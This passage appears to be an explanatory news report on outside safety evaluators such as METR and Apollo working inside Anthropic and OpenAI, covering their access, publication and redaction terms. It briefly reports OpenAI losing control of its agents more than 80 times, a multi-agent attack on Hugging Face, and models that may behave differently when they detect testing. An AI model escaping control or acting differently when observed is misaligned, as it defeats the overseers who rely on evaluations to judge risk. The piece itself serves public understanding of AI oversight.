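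In September, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators. But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's terms then became more generous. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, roughly as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators work under stricter terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission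 to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

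| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
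| Objecting | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. This rule would prevent rumours from reaching the public, but it could also prevent outsiders from learning that staff disagree with the company's official view.

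Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to a safety researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees.

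The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed in September, supports outside assessment but does not specify how evaluators should carry it out. In Europe, the AI Office is asking experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. For now, the companies can choose their evaluators and offer each one different terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings do not influence the companies' decisions.

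### Why companies may still keep secrets

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build one, and a description of weak security might attract thieves. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is generally willing to share details that matter enough, after an internal review. The same information may be both a trade secret and important for judging a risk, so an evaluator and a company can disagree in good faith about a redaction.

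A company may also suffer for being candid. OpenAI admitted to California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the attorney general used the number against it in the complaint and in his public statement. Other companies might conclude that not counting is safer. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so saying less might not have protected it. If a law required every developer to count and report the same kinds of incident, an honest developer would be at less of a disadvantage.

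Even with complete access, evaluators would not know what a model will do. A government's intentions belong to a few people who can explain them to each other and write them down, whereas a model may have no settled aim and may behave well in one setting and badly in another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that evaluators may learn little from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Results are also harder to interpret when many agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

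Unlike anyone who tried to judge Stalin's or Sadat's intentions, evaluators can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. This works less well if the model can tell that it is being tested.
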